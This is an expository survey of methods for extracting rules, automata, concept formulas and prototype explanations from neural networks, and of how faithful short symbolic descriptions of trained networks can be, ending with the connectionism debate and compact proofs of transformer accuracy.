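Towell and Shavlik started with a network built from handwritten rules, in which each hidden unit stood for a concept in the rules. They trained the network on examples and then extracted the corrected rules. One task was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The handwritten rules recognized none of the 53 promoters in the data. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the trained network, which had around 3,000 links, and significantly more accurate than the rules from the four other methods tested.

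These results from 1993 depend on a second assumption, that training leaves the meaning of each hidden unit roughly unchanged. This is reasonable if the units had meanings before training. In an ordinary network they don't, so a reader given a rule such as "at least 2 of units 5, 9 and 12" still needs an explanation of each of the three units.

### TREPAN

TREPAN (1996), described in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree by querying the network, without examining its hidden units. In ordinary tree learning, each split divides the training data, so the splits near the bottom depend on very few examples. To address this, TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and use the network to label them.

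1. The network labels the training examples, so the tree learns the network's answers instead of the true ones.
2. TREPAN chooses which node to split next by computing *reach* × (1 − *fidelity*) for each. Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. A node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so it comes before one with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04.
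3. The program generates random inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that node, and the network labels them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before each split.
4. It picks the best test on a single feature and tries to extend it to a counting test, such as "at least 2 of {a, not b, c}".
5. A node becomes a leaf once the program is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same class. In the experiments, the whole tree could have at most 15 internal nodes.

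Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared its trees with those that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
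| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5. Like other decision trees, they can still contain superfluous conditions. The random inputs TREPAN uses to query the network are a greater weakness, because it draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. Many of these inputs may therefore combine values that never occur together, and the tree may use some of its few nodes to match the network on them.

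### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called its state. A natural symbolic description of such a network is a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every 1.

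Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. One is whether the network accepts a given string, which requires only running the network. The other is whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network and, if not, on which string they differ. An exact answer to this is probably out of reach, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it:

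1. They group the network's states into regions and treat the regions as the states of a second automaton.
2. They look for a string on which the two automata disagree, and run the network on it.
3. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* uses the string to improve it. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits a region.
4. They stop when the two automata agree or the time runs out.

Agreement between the automata does not prove that either one matches the network, though there is good evidence of a match for simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks with state sizes of up to 500 on random languages that need ten automaton states. Most of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they matched their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

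The method also found mistakes that testing had missed. One network had learned to recognize simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search showed that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". The extraction failed for this network, as the last complete automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The counterexamples are still valid, because running the network confirms each one.

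### High fidelity and the single decision

For rule sets and trees, fidelity is usually the main evidence that the description fits. But fidelity is an average, and the rules tend to disagree with the network more often on examples the network gets wrong. On a task about the points where cells cut and rejoin genetic material, Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, but on only 31% of those the network got wrong. For promoters, the figures were 99% and 10%.

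Craven and Shavlik do not report how often TREPAN's tree repeats the network's mistakes, but for tasks with two classes this can be calculated from their table. For promoters, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of the test sequences, and exactly one of them is right each time. The network is 3 percentage points more accurate overall, so the 14.3% consists of 8.65% where the network is right and 5.65% where the tree is right. The network is wrong on 9.4% of all sequences, so both are wrong on the remaining 3.75%. The tree therefore repeats 40% of the network's mistakes, although its overall fidelity is 85.7%. The same calculation gives 58% for protein-coding DNA, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease.

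People are most likely to want an explanation when they suspect a mistake. If a bank's network wrongly refuses a loan, an extracted rule set with 93% fidelity may well approve the same application, in which case it cannot explain the refusal.

Running both models on a case shows whether their outputs match, but the surrogate's explanation can still be wrong when they do. Suppose the surrogate for the admissions classifier is "admit exactly when W and G both hold". Both models reject the applicant who has only work experience and a first application. Under the surrogate, only better grades would change the decision, but under the real classifier, passing the exam would also be enough.

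Fidelity can also conflict with accuracy. In 2004, Zhi-Hua Zhou distinguished rule extraction *for* neural networks from rule extraction *using* neural networks. The first aims to explain a network, so the rules need to reproduce its mistakes. The second trains a network only as a step toward good rules, so it is better to correct the mistakes. In Towell and Shavlik's second DNA task, the extracted rules were more accurate than the network on new examples, which is a success for the second purpose but also means that the rules describe the network imperfectly.

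Recent work still mixes the aims of describing the network and predicting well. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves short rule sets to imitate a network, and can sample the network for examples when the original training data is unavailable. It presents the rules as a translation of the network into readable logic, but also suggests that they generalize well because the network supplies more regular examples than the raw data. This is a reason to trust the rules as predictors, not as a description of the network.

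### Rules that provably hold

An extracted rule can also be proved to hold for a network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ", which must be true for every input. For ReLU networks, checking such a rule is coNP-hard when φ and ψ can combine linear inequalities. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) introduced a method that could verify a counting rule against a network, though Craven and Shavlik objected that it had no way of finding concise rule sets. *Prophecy* (2025) is a tool that learns rules whose conditions specify which hidden neurons are on or off. It offers both statistical validation and formal proof, so a user should know whether a given rule has been proved or only validated statistically.

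Another approach is to restrict the network so that the check becomes easy. A series of papers, mostly from Oxford, does this for *graph neural networks*, which work on facts such as "Ann advises Ben". The network gives each person or thing a list of numbers, and each layer updates each list using the lists of neighboring people or things. The network uses the final numbers to predict facts missing from the data. The extracted rules are written in *Datalog*, a language of if-then statements about such facts. A rule is *sound* for a network if the network predicts everything the rule derives, on every dataset. A set of rules is *equivalent* to the network if it derives exactly what the network predicts on every dataset.

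The restriction is that weights cannot be negative. Networks that take the maximum or the sum over neighbors are then monotone, like the admissions classifier, so new facts never lower an output. Suppose someone proposes the rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". The program builds the smallest dataset that satisfies the "if" part, with two facts about three people, and runs the network on it. It also tests the cases where two of the letters stand for the same person, since the rule covers those too. If the network predicts the conclusion every time, it will also do so on every larger dataset that satisfies the conditions, so the rule is sound.

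Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* that every monotonic max-sum GNN is equivalent to a Datalog program whose rules are applied once. This is surprising for sums, because a node can have any number of neighbors and a rule refers to only a fixed number. But if a unit has a threshold of 7 and each neighbor with some property adds 4, two such neighbors are enough and a third changes nothing. The rule therefore only has to require two different neighbors with the property. The paper shows that a program could compute the rules in principle, but does not provide a practical extractor.

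### The price of soundness

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) trained networks without this restriction and found that they had no sound Datalog rules, even when simple rules had generated the data. Setting more weights to zero increased the number of sound rules but lowered accuracy.

Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, got better results by adding a separate function that scores each possible link between two nodes. Their networks have two layers and 50 numbers per node. On datasets enriched with the consequences of known rules, requiring the networks to be monotonic typically lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Between 40% and 92% of the known rules were sound for the trained networks. On three standard benchmarks, most of the monotonic networks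 were more accurate than the unrestricted ones. The search covered rules with at most two conditions, except on the benchmark with the most kinds of relation, where it covered rules with only one.

A rule can be sound for a network and still be false of the world. On one benchmark, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound for one type of restricted network, but this network was only 53% accurate because it predicted almost everything. The number of sound rules therefore doesn't measure quality.

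Morris and colleagues also prove that if the grandparent rule is sound for a network that takes the maximum over neighbors, a broader rule must be sound too, where the two middle people no longer have to be the same person. In the simplest case, the network would predict that anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent. The broader rule makes this error visible, while someone looking only at a high test score might miss it.

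Many graph networks average over neighbors instead. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) proves that some of these networks have no equivalent program even in first-order logic, which is far more expressive than Datalog, because they can check whether at least half of a node's neighbors have a property. The simple rules that can be sound for them are very limited. Suppose the rule "if x has three neighbors with property A, then x is B" is sound. It must still hold when x also has a million neighbors without the property, and the three then have almost no effect on the average. The paper shows that the rule "if x has a neighbor, then x is B" must therefore also be sound.

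Some networks that tested well had learned false rules. One, trained on data about universities, had about 91% test accuracy but had learned that everything is a publication. Others had learned the sensible rule that all research assistants are graduate students and the unreasonable rule that all graduate students are research assistants. Conversely, on one dataset built from known rules, the networks reached 100% accuracy but had almost no simple sound rules.

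Morris and Horrocks can always construct a sound rule for a single prediction by describing the surroundings of the node in question. These rules had 25 conditions on average. Trying a simpler type of rule first reduced the average to 11.

### Global rules from abductive explanations

Each abductive explanation is proved for a single decision. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines many of them into rules for the whole model, for models that sort documents in a citation network by topic. The model's score for each topic is a weighted sum of the words in a document and in those up to two links away. This makes the worst case easy to compute and lets deletion find a minimal set of words in polynomial time. The guarantee covers removing other words but not adding new ones.

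They then describe each document by the words in its explanation and how many links away each one is, such as "the word 'neural' one link away", and train a decision tree on these descriptions to predict the model's output. On three real datasets, the tree produced 31 to 77 rules with a fidelity of 83.5% to 99.9%. LogicXGNN, an earlier method, produced 153 to 445 rules with a fidelity of 69.7% to 78.6%.

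The proofs don't extend to the global rules. Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that these rules have no guarantee of sufficiency, so the evidence for them is fidelity, as it was for TREPAN. The fidelity figures also make the rules look better than they are, because the program computes each explanation for the topic the model has already predicted. The words it selects therefore reveal part of the answer that the tree is supposed to predict. To apply a rule to a new document, one would first have to run the model and explain its output.

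### Networks built to be read

Another way to close the gap is to choose an architecture whose units are already logical operations. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values range from 0 to 1, and "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). The first hidden unit of the small network used earlier to illustrate solvers, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), computes exactly this. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* trains networks of such units. The formula extracted from a network matches it exactly if every neuron meets a condition given in the paper, and otherwise approximates it with a measurable error.

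All the proved results concern small or heavily restricted models. The graph networks of 2025 have two layers and no negative weights. The citation models have no hidden units, and the largest has about 22,000 weights. Pedagogical methods have no such limit because they only need answers to queries. But larger networks usually compute more complicated functions, and extraction had already failed on the email network, even though a person can describe its language in one line.

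## Explanations in concepts instead of raw inputs

An extracted rule is readable only if its conditions are, and the raw conditions for an image are about pixels. A solver can prove that a few hundred pixels of a handwritten digit guarantee its class, but a reader learns very little from a list of pixels. Several research groups therefore explain models using concepts such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", which people already use to justify their own decisions.

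### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), has two parts. The *concept encoder* gives each concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the *label predictor* computes the class from these scores alone. Developers choose the concepts in advance and need training examples labeled with them. The encoder learns a concept such as "black wings" the way any classifier learns a class.

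There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an already trained encoder. In joint training, both parts learn at once, so errors in the final class also change the concept scores.

Users can correct a concept while the model is in use. A radiologist who sees bone spurs that the encoder missed can set the bone-spur score to 1, and the label predictor computes a new diagnosis. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

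### From concept scores to a rule

The bottleneck shows which concepts the label predictor receives, but not how it combines them. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, obtain a formula in four steps:

1. They run the label predictor on a dataset and round every concept score and every output to 0 or 1.
2. They list the rounded values as the rows of a truth table.
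3. They turn each row with output 1 into a bracket that joins its concepts, or their negations, with "and".
4. They join the different brackets with "or".

In one experiment, a first network scores an image of a digit for the ten concepts "zero" to "nine", and a second decides from these scores whether the digit is even. An image of a 4 gives a row in which only "four" is 1. The even digits produce five such rows, so the formula has five brackets of ten conditions each. One of the networks tested yields exactly this formula. Another drops the concepts with small weights during training and keeps only the odd digits. All the even digits then produce the same row of five zeros, and the rule shrinks to

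> even = ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine.

The two formulas agree whenever the first network detects exactly one digit. If it detects none, as it might for a smudge, only the short rule gives "even". Ciravegna and colleagues assume that their formulas also hold for combinations of concepts that don't appear in the data, so the evidence for a formula is its fidelity, as with most extracted rules. The table gives the results for the type of network that produced the short rule. The decision trees had at most five levels.

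| Task | Network accuracy | Decision tree accuracy | Fidelity of the rules to the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival after intensive care | 80.0% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 90.4% | 85.6% | 94.7% |
| Even or odd digit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 81.6% | 95.2% |

Ciravegna and colleagues write that explanations from a network designed this way match its predictions perfectly, but the last column contradicts this. One of their rules for intensive care predicts death if and only if a patient has had a stroke, is old and does not have atrial fibrillation. Such rules classified only 72% of patients correctly, so this one is not reliable medical guidance.

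Rounding is one source of the mismatch, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same row. Dropping concepts can be another. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives each concept a relevance between 0 and 1 based on the size of its weights, with the most relevant concept getting exactly 1. The network multiplies each concept's score by its relevance, and a training penalty pushes it to rely on few concepts. If three concepts have total weights of 3, 1 and 0, their relevances at the simplest setting are 1, 0.14 and 0.05. The rule includes only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, so it omits the second one, although 14% of that concept's score still reaches the network.

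### Naming hidden units from an ontology

Concept bottlenecks need concept labels before training. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, instead start from a trained network and try to name each hidden unit. Images that activate the unit strongly are positive examples, and images that activate it weakly are negative ones. A *concept induction* program then searches for a description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The description uses terms from an *ontology*, here a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. If the positive images show churches, towers and cottages, the program can go up the hierarchy and propose "building".

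The result is a logical expression about one unit. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports "building" for one unit and "footboard and chain" for another. Exact search is too slow with so many classes, so *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) uses a heuristic program. The proposed expressions need testing.

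*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a unit's name if at least 80% of the images that show the named concept activate the unit. A unit that is active on every image would pass this test for any name, so the study also measures how often other units respond to the same images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) argues that earlier names identify objects but not the visual properties that activate the unit, so it builds its ontology from measured properties of image patches. Even an accurate name describes only what a unit responds to. Explaining a decision also requires knowing how the later layers use that unit. The same applies to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

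### When a score carries more than its concept

A rule over concepts is only as reliable as the match between each concept's name and what the network detects. An encoder can have high concept accuracy without that match, for example by predicting "black wings" correctly from the background of a photo. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) examined which parts of the input the concept scores depended on and found that none of them corresponded to the concepts' meaning.

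The scores can also carry information that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a model distinguishes crows from ravens, which are equally common in the data, and its only concept is "black wings". The true value is 1 for every bird, so no predictor can exceed 50% accuracy from the concept alone. But under joint training, the encoder can learn to give crows a score of 0.95 and ravens 0.75. Both scores round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%, and the label predictor classifies every bird correctly by checking whether the score is above 0.85.

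This is called *concept leakage*. The explanation "a crow, because it has black wings" is false of the model, because its decision depends on small differences in the "black wings" score. A truth table would put crows and ravens in the same row with different outputs, so no formula over "black wings" can match the network. Expert corrections can also introduce errors. If an expert confirms that a raven has black wings by setting its score to 1, the model changes its answer from "raven" to "crow".

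Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced the problem to such graded scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced ways to measure it, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives one of them as

> leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and I is the part of it that disappears once we know the predicted concept ĉᵢ or the true concept cᵢ. For the crows and ravens, H(y) is 1 bit. The predicted score removes all of it and the true concept removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how far the model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. In this example, the difference is 50 percentage points.

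Measured leakage is much lower than in this extreme case. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. A third type of model had leakage of 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the concepts explain the decision. Each figure comes from a single training run.

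### The defense of leakage, and repairs

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. The model should keep the extra information separate from the concepts, so that correcting a concept does not destroy that information. To encourage this, the paper adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when given the correct value of every concept. The penalty would discourage the model of crows and ravens from storing the species in the score for black wings, because correcting that score would erase it.

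The main experiment used a dataset of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional, unlabeled activations reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, they shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models with different random starts.

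This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less convincing about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That is true of the birds' actual species, which the 22 concepts do not determine. But if a model's decision depends only on 22 yes-or-no values, a formula over those values can describe the decision exactly, even when the decision is wrong. No formula over those values can do this for a model that gains 26 points of accuracy from unlabeled activations. Leakage is probably worth accepting for someone who wants accurate predictions and useful corrections, but not for someone who wants a provable rule.

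The most direct fix is to round the scores before they reach the label predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach as an improvised information bottleneck. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, so accuracy on crows and ravens would fall to 50%.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how concepts depend on one another and tests whether this creates leakage. One test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so a model can predict the class well only by using something other than the concepts' meaning. The other replaces the model's concept predictions with the true values and checks whether accuracy drops, which would indicate leakage. The new model showed no sign of leakage in either test. A label-free model, which scores concepts with an existing image-and-text model instead of human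 labels, leaked strongly.

### The same prototypes, two different birds

Prototype-based networks do not need concept labels because they compare the input with examples. The best-known, ProtoPNet, divides an image into patches and compares their internal representations with *prototypes*, which are representations of patches from training images. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, and each class score is a weighted sum of activations. The explanation displays the most active prototypes.

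Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that one such explanation can fit two different predictions. They give the prototypes names only to make the example readable:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
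| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin, while image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The royal beak is the most active prototype in both images, so "because of the royal beak" would explain both the classification of image 1 as a royal penguin and that of image 2 as an emperor penguin.

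An *abductive latent explanation* is a set of facts about the internal representation that guarantees the class for every input that shares them. The simplest method adds prototypes in order of activation until the class is certain. Every prototype left out must have an activation between 0 and the lowest one included. For image 1, including only the royal beak means the others could be anywhere from 0 to 8, which is too wide a range to guarantee the class. Adding the neck patch limits the rest to at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back are at 3 and the crest is at 0. The scores are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two prototypes guarantee the decision. The neck patch is evidence against a royal penguin, but it is included because its activation limits how strong the remaining evidence can be.

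A second method, which also needs no solver, uses distances. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second.

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class and typically displays the ten most active. A guarantee took an average of 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 239 for birds and 897 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations are misleading, but the averages do not quite establish this. Correctly classified cars needed only 12 on average, so some may have needed ten or fewer. The worst-case activations may also not correspond to any possible image. Still, the results show that ten prototypes are usually too few for a proof by this method. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that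 their own explanations are too long for people to use.

Misclassified images needed longer explanations, with 141 prototypes for cars and 352 for birds. With the distance method, explanations for misclassified birds needed all 98,000 patch-prototype pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could be a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

In a follow-up, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to networks that measure similarity differently. On the bird dataset, adding prototypes in order of activation gave these averages:

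| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Seconds per explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 |

PIP-Net uses few weights, none of them negative, so its worst case is easier to bound. The length of an explanation therefore depends heavily on the architecture. The most accurate network in the table needs fewer than a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. The distance methods timed out on TesNet and the Gaussian network.

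These proofs cover only the computation after the image encoder. They guarantee the class for every image with the stated similarities, but do not establish what those similarities mean. Whether a prototype represents a royal beak has to be checked separately, as does whether a score represents black wings.

### Masking pixels instead of encoding the model

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) again explain classifications using pixels, but without a logical encoding. They keep some pixels, replace the rest with a fixed value, and run the classifier on the result. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that still produces the original class. Their program, ReX, ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence and adds them in that order. ReX works for any image classifier because it only has to run the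 model.

On average, the sufficient sets contained 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image. Computing all the explanations for an image took about 6 seconds on ResNet50, a standard network for photographs. People can interpret a connected patch of pixels if it shows, say, an animal's snout, but the classifier may classify it with little confidence. In one example, the sufficient pixels of a washbasin produced the right class with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Kelly and Chockler therefore also compute *complete* explanations. These must keep a chosen share of the original confidence, and removing them must change the class. Matching the original confidence exactly required about 53% of the image.

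Kelly and Chockler prove that causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones if the class has to stay the same for every possible value of the other pixels. ReX does not check this condition. In the experiments it tests only one masking value, which is a much weaker test, as one of the paper's examples shows. A small set of pixels is enough for the class "ladybug" when everything else is masked, but restoring at most 20 more pixels from the same photo changes the class to "newt". All the pixels in the explanation are still present, so they are not sufficient by the abductive definition.

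The definition also allows several masks, including other photographs as backgrounds. Testing an explanation against many masks would make it more credible but would not prove it, because the masks would produce only a sample of the possible images.

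## How faithful a short symbolic description of a network can be

Short descriptions of networks, whether rules, concept formulas or prototypes, disagreed with the network on some inputs. Descriptions that came with proofs were usually long or covered only small or restricted models. Better methods might produce descriptions that are both short and faithful, but there is also an argument that for many networks no method can.

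### The argument from length

The argument runs as follows:

1. A network computes one definite function of its inputs, so an exact symbolic description of it exists.
2. People can use a description only if it is short.
3. For many trained networks, every exact description in terms of the inputs is long.
4. A short description of such a network therefore has to give up exactness, cover fewer inputs, or introduce new terms.

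An exact description exists because computers store inputs with finite precision, so one could in principle list every input with its output. For a network that reads MNIST digits, the list would have 256⁷⁸⁴ rows, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. (The software and hardware have to stay the same, since adding numbers in a different order can change how a computer rounds the sum.)

A short description matters most to someone who wants to understand the whole model. Someone with a single question can use a very long description if they can get the answer from a solver or a decision diagram.

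New terms can make a description much shorter. Suppose a network checks whether an even number of its 20 binary inputs are 1. A formula that joins "and" clauses with "or" needs 524,288 clauses, one for each combination of inputs with an even number of 1s. An automaton that reads the inputs one at a time needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". But a new term helps readers only if they know what it means and the network computes what the term's name suggests.

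### Whether exact descriptions have to be long

The premise most open to doubt is that exact descriptions are long. The hardness results for neural networks don't establish it, because they concern worst-case computing time, not length. Nor does the fact that nearly all functions of 20 yes-or-no inputs take about a million bits to describe. The weights of a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each describe it exactly in about 32,000 bits. Nobody can read that description, but it shows that trained networks are not typical functions.

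Abductive explanations provide better evidence of how short an exact rule can be. If a rule holds for every input, the features it mentions guarantee the class of any input it applies to, so it must mention at least as many features as that input's smallest abductive explanation. For the tabular networks of Ignatiev and colleagues, even the smallest explanations contained about half of the features on average, so exact rules for those networks cannot be much shorter. For MNIST, nobody has found the smallest explanations, so short exact rules remain possible.

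The task can also be a reason to expect a long description. A short, exact description of an accurate cat detector in terms of pixels would itself be a short, accurate definition of a cat photo, and nobody has managed to write one by hand.

Other networks are easier to describe. If a network has two separate modules with ten yes-or-no inputs each, two tables of 1,024 rows each can replace one with more than a million. Training can also shorten the description by removing connections, as it did in the network whose rule for even digits had only five conditions.

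*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The paper describes the network's hidden units as approximating the area under a curve. Without this description, checking the layer means running every input through every weight. For 10,000 inputs and a layer with 512 hidden units and an input and output size of 128, this takes on the order of 655 million steps. The paper aims for a check that goes through the weights once and then does a little work per input, which would take about 75,000 steps.

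The premise is therefore plausible for networks that classify photos or produce language, but false for some networks trained on tasks with a simple mathematical structure.

### Smolensky on rules as approximations

The idea that a symbolic description only approximates a network is older than these methods. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, applied it to the human mind. Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple units, while the older symbolic approach uses programs that manipulate symbols.

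Smolensky distinguishes consciously following rules, as a beginner in physics does, from the intuition of an expert or a native speaker. In his account, rules describe the beginner well, but intuition comes from a network whose units stand for features much finer than everyday concepts. For example, one model of English past tenses represents the word "go" as a pattern over many features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

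An exact account of intuition is therefore generally practical only at the level of the units, which Smolensky calls *subconceptual*. A description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky compares the subconceptual level to quantum mechanics and the level of everyday concepts to classical mechanics, which is extremely useful but only approximates the more fundamental theory.

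This is close to the argument from length, with everyday concepts in place of inputs. But Smolensky presents it as a hypothesis and says he is not arguing for its scientific merit. It also concerns human intuition, so it does not establish how well rules can describe a particular trained network.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

The best-known reply, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, appeared the same year. They object that Smolensky's fine-grained units still represent things, and merely "slice them thinner". Symbolic theories had long used such features too, for example in phonetics. They think the real disagreement is whether mental representations have parts that combine according to rules, as words do in a sentence.

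Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought requires such structure because it is *systematic*: anyone who can think that Ann advises Ben can also think that Ben advises Ann. A symbolic system explains this easily, since both thoughts combine the same parts. They conclude that networks may explain how the brain carries out symbolic processes, but do not replace the symbolic account. If so, an exact symbolic description could exist one level up, just as a program can describe what a computer does without mentioning its transistors. Smolensky considers this possibility and says it would defeat the hypothesis.

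Chater and Oaksford (1990) answered in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had already built structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

How faithfully a short symbolic program describes a trained network is partly an empirical question. A network can behave almost systematically without implementing a symbolic program, so researchers can't rely on behavior alone. They have to look inside the network and measure how closely the program fits.

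### What a short proof gives up

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made such a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences, so the very short description "it outputs the largest number" has an average fidelity of 99.92%. An exact description would also have to specify the errors, about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences for an average network.

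The networks use *attention* to give each number in the sequence a weight, then copy the numbers in proportion to those weights. On average, a number gets 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so in the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4 units of weight and the three 49s get 3 in total. If copying works equally well for all numbers, 50 wins narrowly. The rule emerges from numerical weights and sometimes fails, which fits Smolensky's picture better than that of a network implementing an exact rule.

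Gross and colleagues then used their understanding of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A better explanation should reduce the number of cases the proof has to check. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst case.

| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy proved, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
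| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all numbers well below the largest together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the second row relies on the fact that if these networks are right on certain simpler sequences, they are also right on the sequences that mix them. It cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the provable accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 loses 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy does not change, so the loss measures what the short proof could not account for.

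The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is usually around 10, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel out. If so, a short description could be accurate even though every proof of its accuracy is long.

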